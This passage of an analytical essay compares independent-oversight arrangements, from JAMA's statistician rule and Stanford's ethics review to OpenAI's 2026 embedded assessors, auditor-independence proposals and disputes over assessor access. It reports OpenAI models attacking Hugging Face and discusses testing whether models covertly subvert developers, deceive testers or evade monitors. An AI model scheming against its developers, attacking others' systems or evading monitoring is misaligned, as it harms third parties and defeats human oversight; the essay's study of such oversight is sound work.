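Reed, Hendlin and colleagues (2021), in *The disinformation playbook*, list HEI among the safeguards against corporate interference and call it an effective conduit between the car industry and the EPA. Several of them work for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which is usually critical of industry, so their approval is somewhat more credible. But they give it in a single table entry, with no measurements to support it. They also describe a scheme that doesn't depend on companies' goodwill, in which Italy's medicines agency taxes drug promotion and spends the money on research into how well drugs work.

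A fund of either kind could pay someone with no company ties to score the forty borderline answers in the malware study. The fund would be less useful for the website study, because a committee that chooses projects for their scientific value might never ask what the agent could do to a shop's order form, and a company that wanted the test could pay for it itself.

### JAMA's second statistician

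In 2005 *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, began to require a second analysis of company-funded trials whose data only the sponsor's statisticians had analysed. A statistician at a university or government institute had to repeat the analysis from the full data set, normally at the sponsor's expense. The editors could reject the paper if the authors refused, but only after the trial had ended.

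*JAMA Published Fewer Industry-Funded Studies after Introducing a Requirement for Independent Statistical Analysis* (Wager, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2010) compared the three years before the rule with the three years after it. Company trials became rarer in *JAMA*, but the study found no similar fall at the *New England Journal of Medicine* or *The Lancet*, which had no such rule. Companies probably sent their trials to other journals, although the study couldn't establish whether they were avoiding the expense, the delay or the scrutiny.

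Whether the rule did any good depends partly on which trials moved to other journals. Suppose companies produce 100 trials a year, 10 of them with a misleading analysis. If 30 trials move to other journals, including all 10 misleading ones, *JAMA* becomes more reliable, but doctors who read several journals still see the same 10. Wager and colleagues counted where trials appeared but did not check whether the second analyses changed any results. *JAMA* dropped the requirement in 2013.

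The requirement to register trials, which also dates from 2005, was harder to avoid because many journals imposed it together. An AI conference that required independent scoring of company-funded safety tests would probably lose papers, as *JAMA* did, unless its main competitors adopted the rule too.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University tried the arrangement that best fits the website study. In its Ethics and Society Review, reviewers consider how a project might harm people who have no part in it, a question largely outside an ethics board's remit. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), who set up the review, describe its first year in *Ethics and society review*.

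Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI agreed not to release its grants until researchers had completed the review. The researchers first wrote a statement of the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. A panel of Stanford professors from several fields then read the statement and could ask for changes, sometimes more than once.

The panel considered 41 proposals that year. In a survey afterwards, 58% of the researchers who answered said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all of them were willing to go through it again. This is encouraging, since researchers who resent a review tend to fill in the forms as quickly as possible.

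The survey is much weaker evidence that the projects became safer. The researchers were judging their own work, and the people who had designed the review ran the survey. "Influenced" could mean that a team abandoned a dangerous data set or that it rewrote a paragraph. The survey also had no comparison group, so some teams might have made the same changes anyway. A university could test whether the review makes projects safer by sending a random half of its proposals through it. A year later, outside experts could rate the plans of both groups without knowing which was which.

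A panel of this kind would probably have asked the professor in the website study what the agent might do to other people's sites, but only if the professor had applied for one of the grants. A joint appointee whose company supplies the model and the computers doesn't need the university's money, and so can skip the review. A university could close that gap by making the review a condition of using its students or its name, which the company can't supply.

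### Meta's 2020 election studies

Meta gave outside academics unusual control over publication when it invited them to study how Facebook and Instagram affected the 2020 US election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side and chose the other academics. Meta paid for the research but not for the academics' time. The academics had the final say over what the papers concluded. Meta could object on grounds such as privacy, but not because it disliked a result. The teams also registered their plans in advance.

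The project avoided the main failures of Facebook's mood experiment. The users whose feeds the researchers changed had agreed to take part, and an ethics board at NORC, the research organisation that ran the surveys, had approved the work.

Meta also let an independent rapporteur, Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observe the project. His assessment, *Independence by permission* (2023), appeared in *Science* alongside the first papers. He judged the research rigorous, but found that the academics were independent only because Meta allowed it. Meta's employees handled the raw data and ran the analyses, so the academics had to rely on them to know what data existed and what questions it could answer. Wagner concluded that the project was not a model for future collaborations.

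A later dispute supports his concern. One of the experiments compared Facebook's usual algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Science* that Meta had made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election, which reduced misinformation in the usual feed. The comparison may therefore have made that feed look better than it normally was. The academics had no power over the product they were measuring, although they could write whatever they liked about the results.

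Wagner's account is the best evidence on how the arrangement worked, because he had no paper to defend and could describe disagreements that the authors might have left out. But as rapporteur he could only report, and neither he nor the academics could have vetoed a Meta decision that endangered its users.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is a member of an outside organisation who works inside an AI company for a set time to examine its models or safety work. Outside testers had often seen a model only shortly before release. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such late tests could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo specialises in detecting scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers.

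Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. On September 12, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research welcomed the commitments, but its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that they might "not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The terms for Apollo and Transluce differ in several ways that affect what the public will learn.

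| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, with six staff | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception and manipulation |
| Access | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and some staff | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, with their raw reasoning, and selected tests and transcripts |
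| Publication | Two public reports | One public report, under Transluce's editorial control |
| OpenAI's limits | Can redact confidential information, and must confirm claims that rest only on talks with employees | Can request redactions, approves the staff, and bars results on internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of funding. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, accepts no payment from OpenAI, which supplies the computing power, devices and desks. The assessors can ask for more access during the six-week pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can at least see what it could not examine.

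The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction, because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. If Transluce discovers that such a model deceives its testers, it can't publish the result. Transluce can't halt a release itself, but its complete findings will go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can. Transluce can also take complaints about access or redactions to the committee.

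Under the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish two reports, and OpenAI may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Information from conversations is harder to publish. Suppose an engineer mentions to an assessor that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof, such as the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to describe such limits publicly an essential part of the pilot.

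METR, a non-profit that tests how capable and dangerous AI models are, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. OpenAI selected the run, but METR can decide what to look for within it. The two also have a preliminary agreement for METR to test OpenAI's monitoring systems. For the earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies shared their most capable internal models with METR, then approved which non-public information it could disclose.

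Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. Its researchers study what happens inside a model as it works, and they will report mainly to OpenAI's staff, who can use the findings to fix problems. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Turning down that much money suggests some independence, but OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire also gives it an unusually valuable relationship to protect.

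### Altman's pledge and the access OpenAI gave

Many safety researchers thought the pilots fell well short of what Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

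This would discourage the people an assessor most needs to hear from. An engineer who thinks a manager has ignored a warning is unlikely to raise it if the company will learn about the conversation first. An assessor with access to staff messages might also have noticed the early warnings about the Hugging Face attack, while one with only selected transcripts might have missed them.

In reply, OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with outside assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, said assessors would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. They can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. OpenAI has legitimate reasons for caution, since an outsider who can read every message could leak trade secrets or security weaknesses.

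Those reasons explain why OpenAI might limit access, but they also applied in September, when Altman made the pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz thought people should be glad that OpenAI had voluntarily let in credible assessors, but should still recognise that it had not kept Altman's promise. He noted that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the September pledge.

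By early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed even about the narrower access. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access the company had intended to give. He was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision in public while talks were continuing.

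The announcement can be read either way. OpenAI had promised Apollo "selected" models and records for a first stage, without specifying how many. But Apollo was supposed to assess four claims: that training does not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Records from one part of one model's training are mainly relevant to the first claim. They can't show what models did when OpenAI's staff later used them for work.

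More transcripts from the same source would not solve this. If Apollo examined 30,000 randomly chosen transcripts and found no subversion, it could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about one in 10,000, assuming it would recognise every case. But that conclusion would apply only to the kind of transcript it had sampled. A model could behave perfectly in one stage of training and still misbehave when used in an office where it has real passwords.

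Nightingale similarly judged, in a memo quoted by Faisal, that the access was insufficient to assess the claims. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell below its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo accepted them anyway, presumably because it thought limited access was better than none and might lead to fuller access.

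The dispute has at least put the limits on record before Apollo publishes any findings. Readers will know to ask how much of OpenAI's work a reassuring report covers. The dispute also shows that Apollo is willing to criticise the company that gives it access, which is better evidence of independence than a policy on its website. But OpenAI may therefore choose a less outspoken assessor next time.

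### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Embedded assessors depend on employees who can explain what they are looking at. About six weeks before it announced the pilots, OpenAI dismissed safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to conduct an independent inquiry.

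The two sides give different reasons for the dismissals. OpenAI first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It later told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations of its policies. It did not publicly connect the dismissals with METR. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called the matter a "breach of trust" unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

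Korbak said OpenAI had told him orally that it dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT staff to remove it, but they did not. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

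In a joint letter, they denied any foul play in their dealings with METR and denied leaking to *The Information* concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. ABC News reports that, according to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it in his work with other companies.

Outsiders can't settle who is right, because OpenAI has not named the specific violations. It may be protecting confidential details or the three employees' privacy, and the employees have an interest in presenting themselves as victims. Korbak's account of a verbal explanation would be hard to prove even if it is accurate. If he did send METR something he shouldn't have, the dismissal might be justified, but a contact whose job is to share sensitive information needs to know in advance what they may share.

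The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside auditors. METR is one of the four assessors, so that work did not end. The complaints about narrow access are closer to the restrictions they feared, though OpenAI might have imposed the same limits without the dismissals.

Whatever the true reason, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious. In the terms of the volunteer's dilemma, an employee's cost c of telling an assessor about a danger now appears to include the risk of losing their job, while most of the benefit goes to other people. If both organisations agreed on a written list of what staff may tell assessors before the work starts, honest employees would face less risk and real breaches would be easier to identify.

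### Independence standards for auditors

Ten months before the pilots, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed rules to keep the auditors of leading AI companies independent. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. People who moved between a company and an auditor would have to wait through a cooling-off period. All auditors would work on standard terms, so that companies couldn't shop for a favourable auditor. The paper also called for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

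Shopping for an auditor can greatly raise the chance that a dangerous model is approved, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor has a 20% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, and their errors are independent. A company that quietly asks three auditors and publishes only the best result has a 1 − 0.8³ = 49% chance of getting an approval. Disclosing the fee paid to the auditor that approved the model would not help, because readers wouldn't know about the other two.

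Brundage and colleagues also define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend it for leading AI systems in general. The second requires auditors to have more access to non-public information and to rely less on what the company tells them. They want the most advanced companies to reach this level soon. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this in practice.

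The OpenAI pilots meet some of these standards. OpenAI's protocol covers conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, Transluce takes no fee, and the board committee will get Transluce's full report. But OpenAI chose all four assessors, and each has its own terms. Under the proposal, auditors would also examine a company's safety practices as a whole, including how it makes decisions. Apollo can't do that from one part of one model's training.

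Several contributors to the proposal work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would gain from greater demand for audits. This is a reason to be careful with the claim that companies need audits, but it casts less doubt on the independence rules, which would mostly restrict the auditors themselves. Someone would also have to enforce the rules, and Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Its standards would need government approval.

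Nobody has yet tried these standards as a complete system. OpenAI's pilots are under way, but no one has evaluated them, and their first reports will at best show what the assessors found. To learn whether the pilots made anything safer, someone would have to record OpenAI's plans before it hears from the assessors and its actions afterwards. Stanford's review and the Meta studies have each had one evaluation, neither with a comparison group.

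| Arrangement | Independence | Power to stop work | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ethics board | Moderate: may belong to one of the institutions it oversees | Strong for research on people, none for other dangers | Fair on speed, almost none on protection |
| Health Effects Institute | High: sponsors with opposed interests, and its own committees choose the projects | Can refuse its own funding only | One strong case, no comparison group |
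| JAMA's second analysis (2005–2013) | Moderate: academic statistician, normally at the sponsor's expense | Could block the paper, not the trial | Good on where companies published, none on accuracy |
| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | Moderate: professors at the same university | Could withhold the grant | Weak: one survey by the review's designers |
| Meta's 2020 election studies | Mixed: academics controlled the papers, Meta controlled the data | None over Meta's product | Detailed account by one outside observer |
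| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Limited: OpenAI chose them and controls their access | None of their own, but OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release | None yet: tried but not evaluated |
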